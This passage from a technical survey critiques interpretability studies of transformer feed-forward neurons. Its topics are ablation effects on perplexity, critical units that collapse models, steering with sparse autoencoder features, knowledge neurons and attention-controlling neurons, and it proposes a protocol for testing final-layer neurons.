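In *The Discrete Charm of the MLP*, Balogh (2026) set the whole output of the last feed-forward block in the smallest GPT-2 to zero and measured perplexity on about 500,000 tokens of Wikipedia text. It rose from 32.3 to 37.7, or 16.9%. Zeroing all 3,072 neurons in this layer thus changed perplexity about as much as steering ten neurons did in the toxicity experiment, although the model sizes differ and the texts may too.

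The average hides large differences between tokens. Balogh identified seven neurons that are active on most tokens and grouped positions by how many of the seven were active. For some of these groups, the table gives the perplexity with and without the layer, the KL divergence between the two predictions, and the correct token's probability with the layer divided by its probability without it.

| Active neurons, out of seven | Perplexity with layer | Perplexity without layer | KL divergence | Correct-token ratio |
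|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.4 | 7.7 | 0.414 | 1.15 |
| 2 | 12.2 | 16.1 | 0.315 | 1.05 |
| 4 | 19.5 | 23.3 | 0.238 | 0.97 |
| 6 | 49.3 | 56.5 | 0.206 | 0.90 |
| 7 | 39.5 | 43.5 | 0.212 | 0.85 |

Removing the layer raises perplexity by 43% when none of the seven neurons is active, and by 10% when all of them are. Over all positions, the KL divergence averages about 0.23 nats, but the loss rises by only 0.16. If the divergence is measured from the full model to the altered one, the two numbers would be equal on text that followed the full model's distribution. Some of the layer's changes to the distribution therefore don't improve predictions on this text.

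In the last row, the layer lowers the correct token's probability, with a ratio of 0.85, but removing the layer makes perplexity worse. Balogh's perplexity figures therefore contradict his conclusion from the ratio that the layer's contribution to these tokens is noise and that the model would do better to skip it.

Both figures can be right if the ratio compares average probabilities. Suppose the correct tokens at two positions have probabilities of 0.5 and 0.1 with the layer, and 0.6 and 0.05 without it. Removing the layer raises the average probability from 0.30 to 0.325, but it also raises perplexity from 4.5 to 5.8. Very low probabilities increase perplexity sharply, so a layer that makes the model less confident can improve perplexity while lowering the average probability of the correct token.

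Balogh also tested a single neuron, number 2123, which is active on 95% of tokens when none of the seven is active and on 0.5% when all seven are. Setting it to zero changed perplexity by less than 0.1%, and he concludes that the neuron reflects what the layer is doing but doesn't cause it. However, if the 16.9% were divided evenly among 3,072 neurons, each would account for about 0.005%, so an effect just below 0.1% would be almost 20 times the average.

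Neuron 2123 is also one of the six entropy neurons that Stolfo and colleagues found in the same layer of the same model. Perplexity is a poor test for such a neuron, because the neuron's effects on correct and wrong predictions can cancel out. Measuring entropy in Balogh's experiment might have revealed an effect that did not show up in perplexity.

Setting the whole block to zero has another drawback because it removes whatever the block adds equally to every position and changes the final normalization scale. Replacing the block's output with its average would separate this constant part from the part that depends on the text.

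### A few units that break a model

Some models depend on a handful of units, although a single neuron in GPT-2's last layer may be dispensable. Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, searched 21 models for the smallest set of units whose removal causes a collapse, which they define as perplexity rising at least tenfold on a short text. They added noise to the input embeddings, ranked all units by how much their values changed, and set them to zero one after another, starting with those that changed most. Every model collapsed after the removal of between 3 and 45 units. In Gemma-7B, removing three raised perplexity on Wikipedia text from 10 to 6 × 10²¹. In the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-32B, removing 45 raised it only from 7.4 to 101.

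The critical units cluster in the first and last layers, mostly in the projection that produces the feed-forward block's output. Each seems to be a single entry of the vector that the block adds to the residual stream, and every hidden unit in the layer contributes to that entry. They are probably not hidden units with their own output vectors, because the paper's percentages imply about 226 million "neurons" in Llama 3 8B, whose feed-forward layers have only about 459,000 hidden units. Their token lists would therefore describe a coordinate of the residual stream, not a neuron's output vector.

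A model that gave equal probability to each of Gemma's 256,000 tokens would have a perplexity of 256,000, so a value of 10²¹ means that the model is extremely confident in wrong tokens. After seven units were removed, Llama 3.3 70B answered every sample question with a row of backslashes. A second model could probably predict such a row easily once it had started, so perplexity measured on the generated text could be misleadingly low.

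Qin and colleagues found that perplexity in Llama 3.2 1B rose sharply only when they removed all four critical units together. Removing any one unit left perplexity below 19, and removing any three left it below 25, but removing all four raised it to 1.6 million. Adding up the effects of single removals would have greatly underestimated this increase.

The effect also depends strangely on the strength of the intervention. For two models with 70 billion parameters, they multiplied the values of the critical units by different factors:

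| Factor | Perplexity, Llama 3.3 70B | Perplexity, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1,296 | 12.5 |
| 1 (unchanged) | 5.54 | 7.97 |
| 0.8 | 5.52 | 7.90 |
| 0.5 | 6.09 | 9.91 |
| 0.3 | 2,194 | 11,940 |
| 0 | 3,850,230 | 21,948 |
| −1 | 25.8 | 126 |

Halving these units' values does little harm, but reducing them to 30% destroys both models. Reversing their sign does far less damage than setting them to zero, so their size seems to matter more than their sign. Testing only a factor of 0.5 would have made these units look unimportant.

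The paper argues that the units are not just outliers in scale, because the collapse is the same at three levels of numerical precision. This rules out rounding errors, but not unusually large values. The search favors units with large values because it ranks units by the absolute size of their changes.

### Equal perplexity, different damage

Two interventions can raise perplexity by the same amount but harm very different abilities. Kong, Ning and colleagues (2025) show this in *Negative Pre-Activations Differentiate Syntax* with a perplexity-matched control. In gated models, they examined each neuron's gate product, the input to the Swish function. They selected the 1% of neurons in every layer whose gate products deviate most from a bell curve, and replaced negative gate products with zero. Since Swish never falls below about −0.28, this removes only the gate's small negative outputs.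 Perplexity still doubled in Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B when they did this to 2% of neurons, and in Qwen3 8B at 5%.

For the control, they did the same to the neurons whose gate products were closest to a bell curve, adding more neurons until perplexity on a fixed Wikipedia text rose as much as it had with the selected 1%. This took about 40% of all neurons in Llama, 50% in Mistral and 20% in Qwen.

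The grammar test used pairs of sentences that differ in one detail, such as whether a verb agrees with its subject. The model passes if it gives the grammatical sentence a higher total probability. Altering the selected 1% of neurons caused large drops in accuracy in all three models, while the matched control left grammar largely intact. On eight tests of reasoning, knowledge and reading, the control generally did more harm. In Llama, it raised error rates by about 11 percentage points, compared with about 4 for the selected neurons. The selected neurons did more harm only on TruthfulQA, which tests resistance to common misconceptions.

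Breaking the loss down by token type helps explain the difference. Compared with the control, altering the selected neurons increased the loss most on determiners, punctuation, auxiliary verbs and particles, with no extra loss on nouns, verbs, adjectives or adverbs. Perplexity averages over all tokens, so a large increase in loss on a few grammatical words can raise it as much as a small increase on many other words.

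The control is much better than altering an equal number of random neurons, which barely affects perplexity. But it spreads small changes over 20 to 50 times as many neurons, so some of the difference could come from how concentrated the changes are. The finding is also weak evidence about the final layer in particular. When Kong and colleagues altered Llama four layers at a time, the early layers were the most sensitive, and altering only the first four increased errors on one type of grammatical test by 20%.

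### Choosing what to amplify

Steering needs components that change the output in the intended way before they make the text incoherent. Arad and colleagues propose an "output score" for finding them. They tested it on learned features from sparse autoencoders, not on neurons. For each feature, they take the 20 tokens at the top of its vocabulary projection. They then amplify the feature strongly while the model reads the neutral prompt "In my experience," and find the highest-ranked of the 20 tokens in the resulting prediction. If this token has probability p and rank r in a vocabulary of V tokens, then

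output score = (1 − r/V) × p with amplification − the same quantity without it

A high score means that amplifying the feature promotes a token in its projection's list. The test requires one run per feature and no text about the concept. In Gemma-2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters, features in the first half of the network scored close to zero, and high scores appeared mainly in the last third.

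One feature in layer 22 shows why it matters to amplify by the right amount. Its top tokens are forms of "hair", and its output score is 0.81. With weak amplification, the model continued "She saw" as it normally would. At medium strength, it wrote about a girl and her messy hair, and at high strength it only repeated "hair".

To measure steering, Arad and colleagues generated 50 texts per feature, each up to 20 tokens long, and counted how often the feature's own top tokens appeared. They chose the steering strength with the best ratio of this count to perplexity under Gemma-2-9B. This ratio alone would favor repeating those tokens endlessly, which gives a high count and can give low perplexity. They avoided the worst cases by excluding any strength that produced more than three of the top tokens per text.

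Without a filter, texts contained an average of 0.5 to 0.6 listed tokens. Keeping only features with an output score of at least 0.9 raised this to between 1.1 and 1.4. For late features alone, the filter raised the average from about 0.8 to the same range, so the score helps beyond the choice of late layers. However, part of the gain follows from the method, because the score and the count use the same 20 tokens.

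AxBench is a more independent test, because its judge model rates the text for a concept instead of counting listed tokens. These are the overall scores for two layers of the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-9B:

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder features, as first reported for AxBench | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| Autoencoder features in the new test, no filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| Only features with an output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
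| Asking for the concept in the prompt | 1.075 | 1.072 |

Arad and colleagues describe the improvement as two- to threefold, which is roughly the gain over the first reported results. The gain over their own unfiltered features is 86% in layer 20 and only 21% in layer 31. The filtered averages also cover fewer features, and perhaps easier concepts.

Jørgensen and Hansen use the output score as one step in selecting features. They match features to the tags that users gave to posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, then discard features with an output score below 0.001 and keep the 50 best matches. They also choose the steering strength separately for each feature, whereas the original AxBench test used one strength for all. Steering with the selected features worked nearly as well as LoRA, a method that trains a small set of additional weights, but not as well as prompting.

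They add that the selected features were "surprisingly causal" of their labels even with only the interpretability-based parts of the procedure, which presumably means without the output score. Better labels and individual strengths may therefore account for much of the improvement, so we can't credit the overall result to the score.

One could calculate the same score for neurons, but in the final layer it would add little to the vocabulary projection. As the activation grows, the neuron's vector dominates the residual stream, and after normalization the prediction approaches the logit lens output for that vector alone. The tokens at the top of the neuron's list then become the top predictions almost automatically. The score is more useful for neurons in earlier layers, because later layers can change their effect.

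### A protocol for a final-layer neuron

Measuring a final-layer neuron's effect on fixed text doesn't require rerunning the model, so the following procedure is cheap, apart from the last step, which requires generating text:

1. **Choose the text.** Use ordinary passages that played no part in labeling the neuron. Report results for all tokens and, separately, for those where the neuron is clearly active.
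2. **Draw matched random neurons.** Take them from the same layer and match them for how often they are active and how long their contributions are. Use many draws. When Qin and colleagues removed 1,000 random units from one of the input projections of Llama 3.2 1B's feed-forward layers, perplexity averaged 113 over 100 draws, with a standard deviation of 191, so a single draw could have suggested almost anything.
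3. **Vary the strength.** Replace the activation with its average, then multiply the normal activation by several factors, such as 0, 0.5, 2 and −1. If the loss changes smoothly, small changes should follow the sum of a linear and a quadratic term. A sudden jump means that the effect at one strength can't be extended to another.
4. **Report three results separately.** Give the change in loss, the change in entropy, and the share of positions where the top token changes. Repeat the calculation with the normalization scale frozen, as in the test for entropy neurons.
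5. **Divide the loss by type of token.** At a minimum, separate the tokens that the neuron is supposed to promote from all others, and positions where the model's top token was right from those where it was wrong.
6. **Generate text if the claim is about fluency.** Use the same prompts and random seeds for every condition. Compare the neuron with its controls on repetition, perplexity under a second model and a judge's ratings, and read a sample of the texts.

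For steering, comparing neurons at equal activation can be unfair, because one neuron may barely affect the target words while another makes them appear constantly. Adjusting the strengths until the target words appear equally often allows a fairer comparison of the damage to loss and fluency. If random neurons can't reach that frequency at any strength, that is evidence for the chosen neuron's label. If they reach it with the same damage, the chosen neuron has no special value for steering.

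## What promoted tokens do not say about a neuron's function

Suppose the top tokens on a neuron's list are "tea", "coffee" and "juice". The neuron might be active wherever a drink is a likely next word, or only after the name of a café. It might be active on text unrelated to drinks, where its contribution makes no difference. Someone who calls it a "drinks neuron" is usually making three claims, and each needs its own evidence.

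| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The neuron raises these tokens | Its effect on the logits in real text, including any response from later layers |
| It is active in these contexts | Its activations over a broad sample of text, including passages that fit the description but leave it inactive |
| The model depends on it for this task | Worse performance when someone removes it, compared with removing similar neurons and with performance on other tasks |

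A vocabulary projection shows which tokens a neuron promotes, but not which inputs activate it, because the architecture doesn't require a neuron's input weights to match its output vector. For example, a neuron could be active on recipes and promote the names of months.

### Input patterns and the tokens that follow

In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) compared what activates a neuron with the tokens it promotes in WikiLM, the 16-layer Wikipedia model from the later annotation study. They sampled ten neurons per layer and collected the 25 training passages that activated each one most. Graduate students looked for patterns shared by at least three of a neuron's 25 passages. They found at least one pattern for every neuron, and 3.6 on average. Between 65% and 80% of the passages fitted at least one pattern.

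In layers 1 to 9, most patterns were shallow. One neuron in layer 1, for example, was active on passages ending in "substitutes". From layer 10 on, patterns of meaning were more common. A neuron in layer 13 was active when a sentence broke off inside a time range, as in "between 3 pm and 7", and one in layer 16 was active on text about television shows. Removing the last token also reduced activation less in the upper layers, which fits the annotations. The finding that every neuron has a pattern is weaker than the best examples suggest, because a pattern had to appear in only three of 25 passages to count, and the annotators had no passages from random input directions for comparison.

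Geva and colleagues took the passage that activated each neuron most and checked whether the token that followed it was also first on the neuron's token list. The two almost never matched in layers 1 to 10. From layer 11, the match rate rose quickly, up to 3.5%.

The 3.5% match rate is far above the 0.0004% expected from a random token, but that baseline is too easy to beat. A neuron whose top token is a common word like "of" would match far more often than a random token, whatever activates it. Pairing each neuron's top token with another neuron's passage would be a fairer control. The test is also too strict in one respect, because a neuron that promotes all the months fails if its top token is "May" and the passage continues with "June". So 3.5% isn't an estimate of how many neurons have related inputs and outputs.

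Neurons with very concentrated projections had matches more often. Of the 100 neurons that gave the highest probability to a single token, 46 had at least one match among their 50 most activating passages, but the other 54 had none. Of these 100 neurons, 97 were in layers 11 to 16. The share of matching passages varied widely. For a layer 15 neuron that promotes "part", 92% of the passages continued with that word, as in "in large part". For a layer 12 neuron that promotes "jail", only 4% did.

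### The " an" neuron in GPT-2 Large

A model has to choose between "a" and "an" before it produces the next word. Miller and Neo (2023), in *We Found an Neuron in GPT-2*, asked how GPT-2 does this. They had trouble finding any prompt for which the model predicted " an" (the leading space is part of the token). The one that worked describes picking a pear from a pear tree and ends with "the apple tree and picked". GPT-2 Large, which has 36 layers, gave " an" a probability of 64%.

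They found the neuron in three steps:

1. They used the logit lens to follow the logit of " an" minus the logit of " a" through the layers. It jumped after the feed-forward block of layer 31.
2. They changed "apple" to "lemon", so that the model preferred " a". They then reran the lemon prompt, each time replacing one block's output with its output from the apple prompt. The feed-forward block of layer 31 restored 49% of the original logit difference.
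3. They did the same with that block's neurons one at a time. Neuron 892 alone restored 50%, slightly more than the whole block, so the other neurons together contributed nothing useful.

They looked at the output vector only after this. Its dot product with the unembedding row for " an" was far higher than with the rows for almost all other tokens, and the few other outliers included "an", " An" and "An". They also ran the model on about 10 million tokens of varied text. The more active the neuron was, the more often the model's top prediction was " an", and at the highest activations it always was.

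The weights, the intervention and the activations on ordinary text all agree, which is unusually good evidence for a single neuron. The evidence that the model depends on the neuron is less complete. Miller and Neo call it "crucial", but they tested it only by inserting its activation into the lemon prompt, which was enough to restore half of the preference for " an" in one pair of prompts. They didn't remove the activation from the apple prompt, so the model might still prefer " an" without it.

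The activation data have a similar gap. GPT-2 Large ranked " an" first about 1,500 times in this text, although the token came next 12,000 times. The plot shows the share of " an" predictions at each activation level, but not how many of the 1,500 predictions occurred while the neuron was active. Several other neurons have fairly high dot products with " an" and may account for the predictions made while it was inactive.

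The neuron may also affect the output indirectly, because four more layers follow layer 31. As Miller and Neo point out, the patching result alone would look the same if the neuron lowered " a" or caused a later neuron to raise " an". The output vector makes a direct effect more likely.

How the model decides to predict " an" is still unknown. Patching the attention blocks suggests that information about "apple" reaches the final position around layer 26. Something between there and layer 31 has to turn it into a signal for " an", but nobody identified what. One reader noted that " an" can also begin a longer word, such as "antagonist", so the neuron may not be specific to the article "an".

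Neo, Cohen and Barez (2024) followed up in *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* by asking which attention heads activate neurons of this kind. They took the neurons in the last five layers of GPT-2 Large whose output vectors best matched a single token, and found 20 prompts that strongly activated each one. They counted a head as active on a prompt if its output had an unusually high dot product with the neuron's input weights.

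Some attention heads were active on only some of a neuron's prompts. For a neuron that promotes "as", one head was active on comparisons like "as early as" but not on "such as". A neuron that promotes "number" received input from one head in rankings ("peaked at number one") and from another in phrases like "passport number". The neuron's list of promoted tokens is the same for both uses, so it can't be used to tell them apart.

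These examples are clearer than the average case. GPT-4 wrote a description of when each head is active and then used it to classify new prompts. The average score was 0.575, compared with about 0.5 for guessing. Removing a head lowered the token's probability more on prompts where the head was active, but the drop was small. Neo and colleagues suggest that other heads serve the same function or compensate when one is removed.

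### Do knowledge neurons store facts?

The most disputed inference from promoted tokens is that a neuron stores a fact because it promotes the right answer, such as "Dublin" when the prompt is a question about Ireland's capital. Dai, Dong and colleagues argued in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers* that a handful of neurons express each fact. They studied BERT, a 12-layer model that fills in blanks using the text on both sides.

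For each fact, they wrote several paraphrased prompts and scored every neuron by its effect on the correct answer's probability. They kept the neurons that scored high on most of the paraphrases, about four per fact and mostly in the top layers. Setting these neurons to zero lowered the correct answer's probability by 29% of its value on average, and doubling their activations raised it by 31%. Making the same changes to neurons chosen only for high activation had almost no effect. Pairs of facts about different relations, such as a capital and a birthplace, shared 0.09 neurons on average. The neurons were also more active on web texts that expressed the fact than on texts that only mentioned its subject.

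Dai and colleagues then edited facts by subtracting the old answer's embedding from the neurons' output vectors and adding eight times the new answer's embedding. The new answer became the top prediction in 34.4% of cases, compared with none when they edited random neurons.

#### The reply from grammar

In *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) applied the same search to grammar, using sentences in which "this", "that", "these" or "those" has to agree with a noun. In BERT, they found one neuron for the singular words and another for the plural words, in the same upper layers as the neurons for facts.

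Setting the plural neuron to zero made "these" and "those" less likely, along with words not used in the search, such as "two" and "several". Most singular words became more likely. But "scattered" also became less likely. It can come before a singular noun, as in "scattered rioting", but appears more often with plurals. The neuron therefore seems to reflect which words tend to occur together, and only roughly matches the grammatical rule.

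The edits also rarely changed the model's choice. BERT's accuracy on the grammatical tests fell by at most 5.2 percentage points. For facts, Niu and colleagues cite earlier results in which the method produced the intended answer in 1.7% to 47.9% of cases, depending on the model and dataset. They conclude that feed-forward layers store "token expression patterns" rather than knowledge.

They found similar limits in ROME, a method that edits a feed-forward weight matrix in a middle layer. After an edit to make Rome the capital of Canada, GPT-2 XL completed "The capital of Canada is" with "Rome", but it still completed "Ottawa is the capital of" with "Canada". After another edit, the model completed a prompt about a toothache with "lawyer", but it still completed one about "tooth pain" with "dentist".

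#### Weighing the two arguments

The editing experiment is weak evidence of storage. Adding a large multiple of a word's embedding to a neuron's output vector puts that word near the top of the neuron's token list, so the neuron will promote the word wherever it is strongly active, whatever it did before. Random neurons make a poor control because most are probably inactive on the prompt. A better control would be neurons with equal activation and a similar effect on the output.

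The paraphrase check also doesn't distinguish neurons that store a fact from neurons that promote a token. Dai and colleagues introduced it to filter out neurons that express syntactic or lexical information, but all paraphrases of a fact have the same answer. A neuron that promotes "Dublin" in general would make that answer more likely for every paraphrase and so pass the check, just as the plural neuron passes for "these".

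In their experiment on erasing whole relations, zeroing the output vectors of 20 neurons doubled perplexity on birthplaces and barely affected other relations. But birthplace perplexity was already 1,450 before the edit, so the model had little knowledge of birthplaces to erase. The citizenship results, where perplexity rose from 28 to 38, are easier to interpret.

The reply's evidence also doesn't fully support its conclusion. A model can store both "Ottawa is the capital of Canada" and "The capital of Canada is Ottawa" without treating one as the reverse of the other. Editing one may then leave the other unchanged, just as editing a French-English dictionary doesn't change the English-French volume. An edit's failure to generalize shows that it missed part of what the model represents, and removing two neurons would have small effects if many neurons contribute. The grammar result shows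 that the search finds more than facts, as Dai and colleagues expected.

A direct test would use two facts with the same answer. Suppose someone removes the neurons for Ireland's capital, then asks the model for the capital and for James Joyce's birthplace, both of which are Dublin. If "Dublin" becomes less likely in both cases, the neurons promote the word. If it becomes less likely only for the capital, they are at least specific to that fact or relation.

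#### Answers from 2025 and 2026

Later work has not settled the question. *The Knowledge Microscope* (2025) argues that models contain more facts than neurons, so single neurons must serve several facts, and proposes analyzing learned features instead. The numbers from BERT support this argument. If each of the dataset's 27,738 facts were assigned about four neurons, there would be roughly 115,000 assignments to 36,864 neurons, so each neuron would serve about three facts even if the assignments were spread evenly.

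*Darkness Visible* (2026) argues that so-called knowledge neurons route information that arrives through attention. It applied the attribution method to layer 11 of a model with 3,072 neurons per layer, using 20 prompts. On average, 7.3 of the top 20 neurons were among the 27 that the paper had identified as a routing circuit, compared with 0.18 expected by chance. Eight of these neurons each appeared for at least 16 of the 20 prompts, so they can't be specific to one fact. Setting the top 20 neurons to zero raised the correct answer's probability by 8 percentage points.

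That last result is puzzling because neurons with high positive attribution scores should each help the answer. A neuron's score equals the probability lost when that neuron alone is set to zero. Either the neurons interact strongly, or the ranking also included neurons with large negative scores. The experiment covers 20 neurons in one layer, whereas the original method kept about four from the whole network, with little overlap between relations. The paper leaves open whether its conclusion applies to BERT.

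*MLPs are Hebbians* (2026) still cites the older studies as strong evidence that models store facts in feed-forward layers. This can be true even if the knowledge-neuron claim is false, because a whole weight matrix can encode an association that no single neuron holds. For single neurons, the evidence supports the more modest claim that some of them help to express an answer, and that changing them changes how likely that answer is.

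### Functions that no token list expresses

Some neurons matter mainly because they control an attention head. A head assigns a weight to each position it can read, and the weights sum to one. Heads often put most of their weight on the first token, which carries little information. In GPT-2 Medium, the median head copies a vector from the first token that is 19.4 times shorter than the average for other tokens, so a head that attends only to the first token outputs almost nothing.

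Gurnee and colleagues searched for neurons that push heads into or out of this state. For a neuron with output vector v, scaled to length 1, and a head in a later layer, they calculated

score = (Q · v) · k₁

The matrix Q produces the head's query, which the head compares with each token's key to determine how much attention that token gets. The first token's key is k₁. If the score is positive, activating the neuron increases the head's attention to the first token.

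Suppose a head gives the first token an attention score of 2 and two other tokens a score of 1 each. After the softmax, the weights are 0.58, 0.21 and 0.21. If a neuron raises the first score to 4 and leaves the others unchanged, the weights become 0.91, 0.045 and 0.045. The head now copies almost 80% less from the other two tokens, whichever tokens they are.

Gurnee and colleagues tested one case by deleting the contribution of neuron 3594 in layer 4 from the input of a single head in layer 5, leaving all other routes intact. When the neuron was active, this deletion reduced the head's attention to the first token and made the head's output vector longer. They give five more examples. These tests show that the neurons control the heads, but they don't identify a task that depends on the neurons. The neuron's effect on the next token depends on what the head would otherwise have copied, so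 no fixed token list can describe it. A final-layer neuron can't have this function because no attention block comes after it.

#### Comparing input weights with output weights

We can see another kind of function only by comparing a neuron's input weights with its output vector. If they point in opposite directions in a plain layer, the neuron detects something in the residual stream and subtracts it. Gurnee and colleagues found that almost all of the most frequently active neurons in GPT-2 and Pythia 160M are close to this pattern, and that most of these neurons are in the first quarter of the network. The researchers list the pattern among the results they can't explain.

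The comparison is especially useful for gated neurons. The sign flip that Gerstner and Schütze describe reverses such a neuron's token list, but it leaves the angle between the input weights kᵢ and the output vector vᵢ unchanged. In the simplest case, kᵢ has length 1 and vᵢ = c × kᵢ for some number c. Leaving normalization aside, the neuron changes the state's component along kᵢ to

new component = (1 + c × Swish(gᵢ · x)) × (kᵢ · x)

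With the earlier gate value of 2.86 and c = −0.3, the factor in front is about 0.14, so components of 4 and −4 shrink to 0.57 and −0.57. With c = 0.3, the factor is 1.86 and both components grow in magnitude.

If kᵢ points toward words for drinks, the neuron with negative c moves the scores of those words back toward the middle, whether they were high or low. The labels "promotes drinks" and "suppresses drinks" would both be wrong, even though drinks appear at one end of its list. The vectors of real neurons line up only partly, so few will behave this neatly, but the calculation applies in every layer, including the last.

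### Detecting a concept and naming it

A neuron may respond to a clear pattern and still have no readable token list. Oskin (2026), in *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers*, measures these two properties separately in 12-layer, 125-million-parameter models designed to make the patterns easy to see. Each pure feed-forward unit combines two detectors, A and B, whose values lie between 0 and 1. Its activation is either A × B ("both present") or A × (1 − B) ("A without B"). Training can also blend in some ordinary GELU activation, and it does not constrain the output vectors.

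A detector counts as selective if its values vary enough between inputs and more than half of them are within 0.1 of 0 or 1. In the most readable model, 78% of the feed-forward detectors were selective, but only 38.7% of the units had an ordinary vocabulary projection that fitted a nameable category. Counting units that fitted a category under either the ordinary projection or a tuned lens raised this to 65.3%, mostly through gains in the middle layers.

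In the final layer, only about 10% of units were nameable. A better decoder would not help, because the tuned lens there is close to the identity matrix. Oskin concludes that these units make fine adjustments to many logits instead of promoting a few tokens. A vocabulary projection can therefore be accurate but impossible to summarize in a label.

The share of units that clearly detect something but can't be named may be smaller than the paper suggests. The paper emphasizes the roughly 35% of units that could not be named with either reading, but 22% of the detectors weren't selective. If every nameable unit is also selective, as the paper reports for the ordinary projection, only about 13% are selective but can't be named. The comparison is also indirect, because a detector has no output vector of its own and feeds into units that combine it with another detector. All results come from one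 training run per model, and the proportions may be quite different for ordinary neurons.

Oskin also tested whether the model depends on individual units. Removing any one of the "both present" units typically left the loss unchanged, but removing all of them raised it by 0.65 nats. In a late layer, one unit could detect newlines perfectly. A more abstract pattern, active at clause boundaries and on words like "But", "If" and "When", was spread over 21 units and matched no group of tokens. So the features that are easiest to name may be the ones that single units happen to represent.

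Units with nameable outputs weren't better places to edit the model, either. Oskin added a token's embedding to a unit's output vector, much as the knowledge-neuron experiments did, and measured how far predictions changed at positions where the unit was inactive. Editing nameable units tended to cause more of this unwanted change (a rank correlation of 0.48). Editing units with sharply separated on and off states caused less, which is almost guaranteed because a unit with an activation of zero adds nothing.

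A final experiment compared promoting a word with making the model continue as if the word had appeared in the text. Oskin recorded the next-token distribution after an actual mention of "France". Without any edit, the model's distribution had a KL divergence of 0.77 from this one. Adding the average difference between internal states with and without the concept reduced the divergence to 0.45 and made related words such as "Paris" and "French" more likely. Adding the embedding of "France" made that word more likely but increased the divergence to between 13 and 30. Values that high suggest that the embedding was added too strongly or too late for a fair comparison. Still, promoting the word did not produce the predictions that normally follow a mention of France.
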